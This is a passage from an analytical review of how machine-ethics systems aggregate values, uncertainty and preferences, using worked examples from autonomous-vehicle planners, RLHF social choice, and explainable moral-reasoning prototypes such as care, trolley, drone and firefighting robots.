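It is hard to say whether the discount rate is a technical or an ethical choice. Economists discount money partly because people can invest it and have more later, but nobody can invest a year of life. Future years are also uncertain, but a life expectancy of 50 years already accounts for that. The remaining reason to discount them is mostly the view that later years matter less. At 3.5%, the fiftieth year counts for only about two months. A designer who copied the rate from a financial model would adopt this view without noticing.

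Counting lives and counting years are both arguably ways of treating people equally, since counting lives gives every person the same weight and counting years gives every year the same weight. People who design a score for allocating livers face a similar choice. The metric doesn't always change the outcome, though. If the three people each had 20 years left, all three metrics would favour saving them.

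### Adding up benefits to different people

Even with an agreed metric, designers need a rule for combining benefits to different people. In another invented example, a program can give two people the following benefits.

| Option | First person | Second person | Sum | Sum of square roots | Smaller benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | **10** | 4.00 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | **4.24** | 4 |
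| C | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.10 | **4.2** |

The sum selects A, the sum of square roots selects B, and maximin, which makes the worst-off position as good as possible, selects C. Taking a square root is the same as using an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 0.7 would also select B, but 0.8 would select A.

If the benefits are sums of money, the square roots may only reflect decreasing marginal utility. If the benefits already measure well-being, the square roots give extra weight to whoever has less, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. As in the rescue case, a trace would not show which the designers intended.

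Designers must also decide whether to apply the rule to the benefits or to people's resulting positions. Suppose the second person already has 10 units of well-being and the first has none. Option A then leaves them with 9 and 11, B with 5 and 14, and C with 4.2 and 14.2. Applied to these positions, all three rules pick A. A maximin program applied only to the benefits would still pick C, leaving the worst-off person with 4.2 units instead of 9.

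### Three stages and three kinds of aggregation

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) divides a machine's moral decision-making into three stages, which can be used to locate choices like these. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant factors and judges how each option does on them. In moral assessment, it determines which options are permissible. In moral decision, it selects one of these, and may also consider efficiency or a user's preferences. If no option is permissible, it needs a fallback, such as choosing the least objectionable option or asking a person.

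They also distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines several factors, or the interests of several people, into one evaluation. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible circumstances and across moral theories that might be right. Social aggregation combines different people's preferences or judgments.

The running example is a program that moderates content on a social media platform. It has to decide whether to remove a photograph from an article about the dangers of chemical weapons. The photograph, known as "Napalm Girl", shows a naked child and documents the horrors of war. Each option gets a mark on each of three factors.

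| Factor | Remove | Leave up |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | + | − |
| Is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| Is historically important | − | + |

If the program counts plus signs, it leaves the photograph up. If an option needs two plus signs to be permissible, only leaving the photograph up qualifies. If a single minus sign vetoes an option, neither option is permissible. Baum and Slavkovik also try a priority rule, under which only the most decisive factor counts. They make historical importance decisive for removal and nudity decisive for leaving the photograph up, so both options get a minus and tie. Using the same factor for both options would be more natural, but the outcome would then depend on which factor is used. Historical importance favours leaving the photograph up, and nudity favours removing it.

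The count of plus signs also depends on how the designers list the factors. When Baum and Slavkovik introduce the case, they mention that the person in the photograph is still alive, but they leave this out of their table of scores. If that fact were counted in favour of removal and against leaving the photograph up, the options would tie at two plus signs each.

They propose four conditions for any rule that combines values, and describe them as minimal and widely accepted:

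- The rule returns a single value unchanged.
- Adding a neutral value makes no difference.
- Adding a positive value improves the result.
- If one set of values is at least as good as another in every position, its overall evaluation is at least as high (the Pareto condition).

These seemingly harmless conditions exclude maximin, which evaluates an option by the benefit to the worst-off person. Suppose a third person joins the two people under option C and receives a benefit of 1. The third condition requires the overall evaluation to rise, but under maximin it falls from 4.2 to 1, and a plain average falls too. Anyone who thinks a machine should put the worst-off first will therefore reject one of the "minimal" conditions on ethical grounds.

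For uncertainty, Baum and Slavkovik adapt expected utility. The program treats each combination of a context and a moral theory as a possible outcome, with its own probability and score. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that the designers are 60% confident in a theory that scores leaving the photograph up at 1 and 40% confident in one that scores it at −2. Both theories score removal at 0. The expected score for leaving it up is

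0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

so the program removes the photograph. If the designers rescale the second theory so that its lowest score is −1, the expected score becomes 0.2 and the photograph stays up. Neither theory says how its units compare with the other's, so the designers have to choose an exchange rate.

### Does asking people remove the moral choice?

The same sum could represent a survey in which 60% of users score leaving the photograph up at 1 and 40% score it at −2. The average again favours removal, although most users want the photograph to stay. Developers who cannot agree on a moral theory may hope to avoid the problem by combining what people want. Baum and Slavkovik see this strategy in much current work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and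 developers train the model to produce the kind of answer those people prefer.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. Social choice theory studies ways to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Drawing on Seth Baum's earlier work, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik object in a 2025 paper that combining preferences only moves the moral choices elsewhere, and often makes them harder to see. Somebody still has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

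A small invented vote supports their last point. Suppose 100 users rank three policies for the photograph.

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Remove | Show with a warning | Leave up |
| 35 | Leave up | Show with a warning | Remove |
| 25 | Show with a warning | Leave up | Remove |

Three common voting rules produce three different results from the same ballots. If the policy with the most first choices wins, the platform removes the photograph. If voters compare the policies two at a time, the warning wins by 60 to 40 against removal and by 65 to 35 against leaving the photograph up. If the platform eliminates the policy with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, it eliminates the warning, and leaving the photograph up beats removal by 60 to 40.

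Further research will not find a rule without drawbacks. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can always satisfy three attractive conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another if everyone in it does, that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person dictates the result.

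This also shows why Conitzer and colleagues' proposal is useful. A developer who has collected feedback from 100 people has to combine it somehow, and social choice theory can show what each method does. According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer and colleagues emphasise two properties. The first is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option should not change the result. Counting first choices lacks this property: if 40 votes for removal were split evenly between two almost identical removal policies, leaving the photograph up would win with 35. The second is strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Baum and Slavkovik call both properties relatively uncontroversial. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks a single winner without using chance, and at least three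 options can win, it is strategy-proof only if one voter dictates the result.

Baum and Slavkovik have more doubts about anonymity, which requires a rule to ignore who holds which preference. A doctor's judgment may deserve special weight in deciding which patients to treat first, and people's experience may affect how well they understand a moral problem. Some decisions may also belong to an individual rather than the group. Someone who wants her own phone to block nude images has good reason to object if the manufacturer averages her view with everybody else's. The economist Amartya Sen showed that guaranteeing individuals even modest authority of this kind can conflict with the Pareto condition.

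The relocation argument is sound, but relocating a choice can still be an improvement. People who will never agree about nudity and history may agree to settle the matter by a vote, which gives the people affected a say. One can also hold that social choice theory should guide developers without claiming that its guidance is morally neutral. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject social aggregation, but want developers to state its assumptions and let people challenge them, which seems compatible with using the theory.

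### Sharing chances fairly

Expected utility is an aggregation rule too, since it combines possible outcomes into one number. It has no place for the thought that people with equal claims should have equal chances. Suppose that, on another afternoon, Ann and Ben would each gain exactly four days from the surgery's free appointment. The program could give it to Ann, give it to Ben or toss a coin. The coin has an expected utility of

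0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4

which is the same as for simply choosing Ann. Many people would think the coin fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. The formula cannot agree with him, because the expected utility of a lottery is an average of the values of its outcomes, and an average is never higher than the highest value in it.

In practice, a program has to handle ties somehow. Python's standard max function returns the first option it finds with the highest value. If the surgery's program used this function and listed callers alphabetically, Ann would win every tie with Ben, and there would be no grounds for objecting based on expected utility.

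Giving people a fair chance also lowers the expected benefit when their claims are unequal. On the original afternoon, Ben's expected benefit was 4.0 days and Ann's was 3.6, so a coin toss would save 3.8 days on average. In a choice between certainly saving one person and certainly saving three, a coin toss would save two people on average instead of three. The philosopher John Taurek nevertheless defended tossing a coin in cases like this because it gives each person the same chance of survival. Baum and Slavkovik cite him as the most famous critic of adding up values.

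Defenders of expected utility can reply that fairness is part of the outcome. An appointment that Ben wins in a fair draw may be better than one he gets because the program picked him. The designers could then add a bonus for using the draw, and on the original afternoon any bonus above 0.2 days would make the program toss the coin. But they would have to say how many days of illness a fair draw is worth. They would also have to let the value of an outcome depend on how it came about, which fits less well with the idea that only outcomes matter.

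Alternatively, the designers could change the order of the calculation. Suppose they use the sum of square roots for the appointment worth four days. If the program takes the square roots of what the callers end up with and then averages over the two results of the toss, the coin scores 2, the same as choosing Ann. If it first averages each caller's days, which gives two each, and then takes the square roots, the coin scores √2 + √2, or about 2.83, and beats choosing Ann. With a plain sum, the order makes no difference. The order here expresses an ethical view about whether fairness concerns people's chances or what they eventually get, unlike the order of the random draws in the rescue simulations, which was arbitrary.

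Once the coin has landed for Ben, Ann has no chance left, so a program that gives weight to chances will toss again if it repeats the calculation. To avoid this, it has to keep a record that Ann has already had her chance, but a procedure that evaluates only future outcomes ignores that information.

### A planner with explicit weights

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents software that combines several of these rules in one formula. The software repeatedly generates many possible paths for an automated car and estimates the risk each creates for every road user. It then sorts the paths into levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and chooses the path from the best level that scores lowest on a cost function. Normally this function includes risk, comfort and progress towards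 the destination, but if no path is valid, it includes only risk. The procedure corresponds fairly well to the stages of evaluation, assessment and decision.

Geisslinger and colleagues define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted the harm model to American crash data, and it uses speed, mass, angle and point of impact, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately leave out age and gender. The cost of risk is

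J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

where each *w* is a weight and the other terms are as follows:

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk across road users.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
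- J_R, the responsibility principle, reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The formulas in the preprint need two corrections. It prints the last term, for responsibility, as J_B, which would cancel out the first term, for average risk. It also divides the average risk, but not the responsibility term, by the number of road users. With four road users, the two terms together would reward the car for endangering anyone whose share of responsibility was above 25%. Geisslinger and colleagues say using the same weight for both terms prevents this, so they presumably meant to divide both.

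They don't recommend particular weights or a maximum acceptable risk. They think a consensus among all road users should set these, and that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different ones. Value aggregation would then depend on social aggregation. For their own test, they weighted all the principles equally.

Equal weights have surprising effects, though they may sound neutral. Suppose the car can pass a cyclist in three ways, with these invented risks, given in ten-thousandths.

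| Path | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Average + difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

If only the Bayes and equality terms count, the planner chooses path 2, which is a defensible trade-off. It would choose path 1 only if the Bayes weight were more than six times the equality weight. But it also ranks path 3 above path 1, although path 3 is four times as dangerous for the passenger and no safer for the cyclist. This violates the Pareto condition, and philosophers who object to equality as a goal in itself call it "levelling down". Whenever the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight, the planner can rank a path higher because it raises the safest person's risk, even if no one else is safer, though the other terms might prevent this in a particular case.

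Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence either. If every collision in the example has a probability of 0.1%, the cyclist's possible harm on path 1 is 0.8. With γ at 1, the maximin term is 0.8, while the equality term is 0.0006. γ would have to be about 33 for the two terms to be the same size. A reader told only that the weights were equal couldn't tell which principle mainly determined the car's path.

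### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle. The 100 highest risks to each group were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one for pedestrians and cyclists, and about the same for the car itself. But the accidents that occurred in the simulations caused similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists under these two planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

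The test therefore supports considering other people's risks, but provides little evidence about how to combine them. It did not compare different weights, so it does not show how much each principle contributed. In a 2023 press release, the Technical University of Munich, where the three researchers worked, announced plans to try the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, point out that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the planner may correctly rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver doesn't know that it is. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. This seems mistaken, because the planner's harm model uses the masses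 of both parties and treats pedestrians separately. They also cite Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo's criticism that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose each other. The Bayes and equality principles do so in the cyclist example, so the weights determine the outcome.

In 683 simulated scenarios, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared a planner that minimised the car's own risk with one that minimised the average of the car's and other people's risks, each judged from that party's point of view. The second planner reduced the risk to each other road user by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9%. A third planner, which considered only other people's risks, did worst overall because it put the car in too much danger. But overall risk was measured by the same average that the second planner tried to minimise, so its good result is not surprising. The researchers also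 set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car's movements.

Even a comparison between planners needs an aggregation rule. Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the highest risks, while Tolksdorf and colleagues reported averages as well as maximums. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, distinguish between scoring a system by the number of its decisions that are unacceptable and by the proportion that are. A system with 10 unacceptable decisions out of 1,000 does worse by number than one with 5 out of 100, but better by proportion.

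*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train a car by trial and error. The car earned points for good driving, while a separate limit constrained its ethical cost. On 75 real traffic scenarios not used in training, the average risk to others was 0.071 with the strictest limit and 0.099 for a car trained to protect only itself. Results varied by about 0.07 around both averages, so the difference is modest. The average risk was 0.398 for a system trained without any ethical cost. Loosening the limit from 0.6 to 1.0 raised the average risk from the ethically trained car to 0.099, so the choice of limit mattered about as much as the choice between ethical training and training the car to protect only itself.

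The points involve further trade-offs. The car gains 25 for arriving, loses 10 for hitting another vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for driving off the road. On points alone, setting off would be better than staying put as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian was below 62.5%. The ethical limit is meant to rule out such driving. The points are therefore not Li and Okhrin's estimate of what a pedestrian is worth, but they still influence what the car learns.

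The two designs also differ in how well their choices can be explained. A planner that computes a cost for every path can log how much each principle contributed to the choice. The trained car used the ethical terms only during training, so when it stays behind a cyclist instead of overtaking, its calculations contain no separate figure for equality or for the worst possible harm.

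## Systems built to explain their moral decisions

In driving software, a log of each principle's contribution is a by-product. Other researchers have designed systems with explaining moral decisions as a main aim. Four such systems, published between 2018 and 2023, are research prototypes, so they show what researchers had tried by 2023, not what the newest systems can do.

*Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) describes a scale from black boxes to systems that give an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision. All four designs belong near the top of this scale because anyone can inspect their rules and scores. They are therefore a good test of how fully moral decisions can be explained when complexity is not an obstacle.

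### A care robot that learned its priorities from cases

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) explains the decisions of a robot that looks after an elderly person. The robot starts from ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether its battery is low. A decision tree, which the developers derived from an ethicist's examples, uses these to score six possible actions on seven duties, from −2 (violates the duty a lot) to 2 (satisfies it a lot).

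In the main example, the battery is full, and the patient has refused her medicine after a reminder. Four actions satisfy at least one duty. All four score 0 on the three duties not shown in this table.

| Action | Staying ready for work | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn her that an overseer will hear of it | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
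| Wait for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses, rather than adding up their scores, which would leave warning, waiting and charging tied at −1. Each clause is a list of minimum differences between the two actions' scores. One clause makes an action preferable if it is at least one point better at preventing harm and at most two points worse at doing good, with further limits on two other duties. This clause ranks warning above both charging and waiting. Warning is exactly two points worse than waiting at doing good, so if the limit had been one point, no clause would have ranked either of them above the other. Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, so a different clause ranks warning above notifying.

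The developers generated these clauses with GenEth, the program that Dennis and Fisher credited with justifying its choices, rather than writing them by hand. Ethicists give the program pairs of actions for which they agree on the relevant duties, the scores and the better action. It starts with limits so low that any action counts as preferable to any other, and raises them until the principle matches the ethicists' judgment on every pair.

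Liao and colleagues explain choices using formal argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasoning as arguments that attack one another. Each of the four actions gets an argument in its favour. If the principle ranks one action above another, the first action's scores and the relevant clause together form an attack on the second. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the robot warns. If someone asks why it didn't charge its battery, the system can cite the clause and both sets of scores. The answer leaves out doing good because both actions score −1 on it.

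The same method can explain the robot's beliefs. If its sensors report that the battery is both low and full, and it has information that the battery is faulty, the argument that the battery is low defeats the argument that it is full.

A patient who refused her medicine may be more interested in the clause itself, which sets no effective limit on the loss of autonomy. Its minimum difference for that duty is −4, the lowest that scores between −2 and 2 can produce. A one-point gain in preventing harm can therefore outweigh the greatest possible loss of autonomy. This apparently strong ethical position may be an accident. The program raises a minimum only when a training case requires it, so perhaps no ethicist considered a case with a small harm and a large loss of autonomy. She can't tell from the explanation whether this happened, because Liao and colleagues left linking the principle to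 its training cases for future work. They report no test with users.

### Asking why the robot rejected another plan

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) built a planner that can explain why it did one thing rather than another under three ethical principles. A plan is permissible under their version of deontology if it contains no inherently bad action, under utilitarianism if it leads to one of the best reachable states, and under do-no-harm if it causes no bad outcome.

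Their example is the trolley problem. A train is heading for five people, and a conductor can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. The model assigns −5 to the death of the five and 5 to their survival, −1 to the death of the one and 1 to that person's survival, and 0 to both pulling the lever and not pulling it. The final state therefore scores 5 − 1 = 4 if the conductor pulls the lever and −5 + 1 = −4 otherwise.

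Suppose the planner follows do-no-harm and recommends refraining, and the conductor asks why he shouldn't pull the lever.

1. The system turns the question into a constraint: the plan must include pulling the lever and must satisfy do-no-harm.
2. It searches for such a plan and finds none.
3. It drops the principle, searches again and finds the plan of pulling the lever.
4. It works out why each plan is permissible or impermissible.
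5. It reports the difference. Refraining does not cause the five deaths, whereas pulling would cause the one.

For step 4, the system identifies everything that would have to change for the plan to be permissible. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one alone makes it impermissible, so the explanation includes both.

The conductor can then ask the same question under utilitarianism. The system answers that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. But it still evaluates refraining by the do-no-harm principle, so it finds both options permissible, each under a different principle. In the example, the conductor agrees with the utilitarian result and pulls the lever, although the system has given him no reason to prefer that principle.

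The verdicts also depend on how the designers described the situation. In the model, the five deaths are already a fact at the start, and refraining doesn't change it. If the designers had listed the deaths as an effect of refraining, do-no-harm would have forbidden both options. Deontology permits pulling the lever only because the designers gave that action a value of 0. A value of −1 would change the deontological verdict but not the utilitarian one. When the system explains that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, it is restating the value the designers assigned.

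Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations online. They recruited 300 people and kept 245 after removing those who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. The reported group sizes add up to only 242, which also fits the statistical tests. Each participant read a robot's judgment of the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Participants then predicted how the robot would judge pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

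The predictions depended strongly on the principle. People who had read the utilitarian explanation were more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing. But explanations did not work significantly better when they also covered the alternative. The two most notable differences had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07.

This is reasonable evidence that people can pick up a simple principle from a sentence or two. The study had no group without an explanation, though, and participants read fixed texts instead of questioning the system. The deontological text also said that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, but it didn't mention pushing people off bridges. Participants who predicted that the robot would object had to judge for themselves that pushing someone is inherently bad. They did so easily, presumably because nearly everyone agrees that it is. They might have guessed wrong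 about a disputed action.

### Looking back from each possible outcome

The trolley model contains no uncertainty. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) adds it by programming an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. He suggests judging a risky choice by how it would look afterwards under each possible outcome. Suppose someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses and loses, she can still defend her choice, because an even chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple. She couldn't defend taking the apple and passing up that chance, so she should toss the coin.

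The program takes a list of actions, the possible outcomes of each with their probabilities, the values of those outcomes and any forbidden states. Each outcome yields an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. When outcomes have values, a better outcome of another action defeats this argument if that other action's expected value was at least as high. For each action, the program then adds up the probabilities of the outcomes whose arguments are undefeated, and it chooses the action with the highest total.

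The test case is a university library system. A student starts revising the night before an exam, and the system knows from its records that all the other students borrowed the same book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60% chance that the student will use it, which would raise the chance of passing from 30% to 70%. There is also a 5% chance that the other students will find out how the system used their data. The overall chance of passing after a recommendation is

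0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

compared with 0.3 without one. Kolker and colleagues try several sets of values. They don't print the expected values in this table, but these follow from their probabilities.

| Value of passing | Value of others finding out | Recommend | Don't recommend | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 1 | −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| 1 | −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |

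The choice changes when discovery is 4.8 times as bad as passing is good. In the last row, it would also change if the chance of discovery were 4% instead of 5%. The program also accepts verbal estimates, such as "probable", which stands for 75%, give or take 12 points. With estimates that loose, nobody could be confident about a difference of 0.01.

In all three rows, the program chooses the option with the higher expected value. This is because, when all the values are on one scale and nothing is forbidden, no outcome of the option with the highest expected value can be defeated, since every attack fails the second condition. In Thoma's rescue case, the program would therefore always choose Accident 2. If the rescue failed, its explanation could be that the expected number saved had been higher there. A cautious coordinator would not accept this as a defence, because she rejects the expected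 number saved as the standard. Here, looking back from each outcome makes the risk-neutral choice easier to explain but does not support risk neutrality.

The results can differ when the designers put values into separate classes, so that anything in a higher class takes priority over everything in a lower one. If discovery is in a higher class than passing, the system won't recommend the book, however small the risk of discovery. Kolker and colleagues admit that this needs careful handling. If a holiday were in a higher class than apples, even a tiny chance of the holiday would outweigh a lifetime's supply of apples.

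In their last test, Kolker and colleagues forbid misuse of the other students' data but still give passing a value of 1. Every argument for recommending the book then fails. The argument for not recommending it that is based on the student not passing also fails. (That outcome has a probability of 0.7, although one passage gives 0.3.) Not recommending the book therefore wins by 0.3 to 0, and they call the case a moral dilemma.

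However, the printed algorithm implies a different result. When two theories attack opposite arguments, it counts neither attack, so not recommending the book would score 1. The system would make the same choice but explain it differently. With a score of 0.3, the explanation would have to include a serious objection to the choice, while a score of 1 would suggest that there was none.

Kolker and colleagues think this procedure resembles an ordinary argument, in which one person complains that an action broke a principle and the other replies that the alternative was more likely to break a different one. This seems plausible, but they don't report testing it on users. The program doesn't search for possible outcomes, so someone has to list them first.

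### Three ethical frameworks and one drone

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) presents a model that applies three ethical frameworks to the same dilemma and reports whether a decision is acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined under each, without combining them into one choice. The model represents a situation as a list of facts, each of which takes one of two opposite values, such as "humans safe" or "humans harmed". A decision leads to an event, which changes some of the facts. The model assumes all these effects are certain.

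The utilitarian framework compares the good and bad facts that result from each decision. The deontological framework's verdict depends only on whether the decision itself is good, neutral or bad. The third framework is the doctrine of double effect, a traditional set of conditions under which it is permissible to cause harm in pursuit of something good. In this version, the decision must not be bad in itself, no bad fact may be a means to a good one, and the bad facts must be proportionate to the good ones.

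In the paper's own dilemma, a military drone is about to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an important munitions factory when the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which would destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed, or it can continue its attack on the launcher and let the missile hit the shed. The table also includes the dilemma of the man on the bridge.

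| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the aggregation rule |

The system can explain each verdict by listing the conditions that the decision meets or violates. Blocking the missile fails under double effect because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about this verdict, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. If they had not counted the loss of the drone as a bad fact, blocking the missile would have passed all three conditions.

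The last verdict in the table depends on how the model compares several facts at once. The designers assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. One rule requires each bad fact to be proportionate to at least one good fact, and destroying the launcher passes. The other requires each good fact to have at least one bad fact proportionate to it, and destroying the launcher fails because no bad fact is proportionate to saving the drone.

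This second rule is a poor test of proportionality because adding more bad facts can never make a decision fail it. In another of their examples, pushing the man off the bridge also makes the agent a murderer. They assume that becoming a murderer is not proportionate to saving five people, but the decision still passes the second rule because the man's death is proportionate to saving them.

The utilitarian verdict on the drone also depends on the assumption that human lives take priority over any goods. Without it, the framework can't rank the two decisions. This priority is in tension with the assumption under double effect that saving a factory can be proportionate to harming people.

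### What each system explains and what it takes as given

| System | What the explanation covers | What stays a given | Test with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | The scores and clauses that defeated the other actions, and how the robot resolved conflicting sensor readings | The duties, the ethicists' verdicts and the examples behind the scores | None reported |
| Krarup and colleagues | Why a plan is permissible under a principle, and how it compares with the user's alternative | The utilities, the effects of each action, the three principles and the choice between them | 245 people, who read fixed texts and predicted one judgment |
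| Kolker and colleagues | How well an action can be defended from each possible outcome | The list of outcomes, their probabilities and values, and the forbidden states | None reported |
| Bonnemains and colleagues | Which of each framework's conditions a decision meets | The choice of facts, their labels and rankings, the proportionality judgments and the aggregation rule | None reported |

All four systems can provide a trace of the calculation and the rule behind it, but not the designers' reasons. They can justify decisions only by the principles that people put into them. This supports Peterson and Broersen's view that a system can't explain its designers' technical choices as its own decisions.

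Bonnemains and colleagues are the most open about the subjective parts of their model, which they list, starting with the selection of sensors and facts. They claim that formal methods help people identify and locate subjectivity, not that they remove it. The drone example supports this claim. Someone who objects to the verdict on destroying the launcher can point to the aggregation rule as the source of the disagreement, which would be much harder to locate in an opinion written in ordinary prose.

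### Can one set of arguments both decide and explain?

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) make the more ambitious proposal that a system should decide by weighing arguments and then store them, so that explanations are a by-product of the decision.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that can either answer a patient's request or recharge. Suppose it has enough power to resuscitate a patient now, but not to return to the charging station afterwards. If further emergencies are likely, the robot may maximise expected utility by leaving the patient and going to recharge. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, and that people would not trust a robot they had seen leave. They therefore want moral principles to restrict which options it may choose.

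The robot isn't told what a request is for. Patients can't state how urgent a request is, because they might exaggerate, so the robot has only probabilities for the possible tasks. For each possible task, it creates an argument for every principle that would apply. The strength of an argument depends on how probable the task is and how important the principle is.

This has an advantage over explanations constructed afterwards, which may not match what produced the decision. Here the arguments in the explanation are the ones that determined the choice, and a person could work through them and reach the same result.

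But the framework takes the principles and their ranking as given, along with the utilities and probabilities. The ranking also has to become a set of numbers, and many sets of numbers fit the same ranking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a request is an emergency and a 90% chance that it is a minor task for which the battery is too low. One principle tells the robot to answer emergencies, and a lower-ranked one tells it to recharge before minor tasks that would leave it stranded. If the lower principle has a weight of 1 and the higher one a weight of 5, and strength is probability multiplied by weight, the argument for answering has a strength of 0.5 and the argument for recharging 0.9. The robot recharges. With a weight of 10 for the higher principle, the strengths are 1.0 and 0.9, and it answers. (These numbers are invented, but both weights respect the ranking.)

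The multiplication also brings back the kind of trade-off that the principles were supposed to restrict, since a low battery can outweigh a possible emergency. Baum and colleagues mention that designers could give some principles infinite weight, so that the robot would answer every request that had any chance of being an emergency, however low its battery. They treat this as one of several design decisions that the ranking leaves open.

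Their framework therefore ensures that the explanation matches the decision, which matters to anyone checking whether the robot followed its principles, but it moves the ethical choice into the weights. A patient's family could learn from the stored arguments that the robot went to recharge because the weight was 5, but they would have to ask the designers why it was not 10.

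## Experiments on explanations of moral decisions

An explanation that matches the decision may still be of little use to the patient's family. Experiments with users can show how people use an explanation, but checking its accuracy takes a different kind of experiment. This is especially true for language models, which now give reasons for their moral verdicts although nobody wrote down their utilities.

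### A firefighting robot that shares decisions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts. Each participant worked with two simulated firefighting robots, which searched burning buildings for victims in tasks of up to 15 minutes. The tasks involved decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured person. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, roughly on a scale from 0 to 6. If the score was above a threshold, the robot left the decision to the participant; otherwise, it made the decision itself. Participants could overrule this allocation either way.

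The researchers fitted the scoring formulas to ratings from a survey of 54 people. For a rescue by firefighters, the score starts at 6.47 and falls by 0.05 for each minute left before the building could collapse. It falls by a further 1.91 if the temperature is below a safety limit and by 0.48 if the fire is close to the victim.

The two robots differed only in their thresholds, which were 3.5 and 5.0. If the building is too hot, 50 minutes remain and the victim is far from the fire, the score is 3.97, so the less autonomous robot asks the participant and the more autonomous one decides. If the victim is close to the fire instead, the score is 3.49 and both robots decide for themselves. The survey suggested that people become uncomfortable with a robot deciding for itself when the score reaches about 4.2. The researchers chose thresholds on either side of this score, partly because half and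 whole numbers are intuitive.

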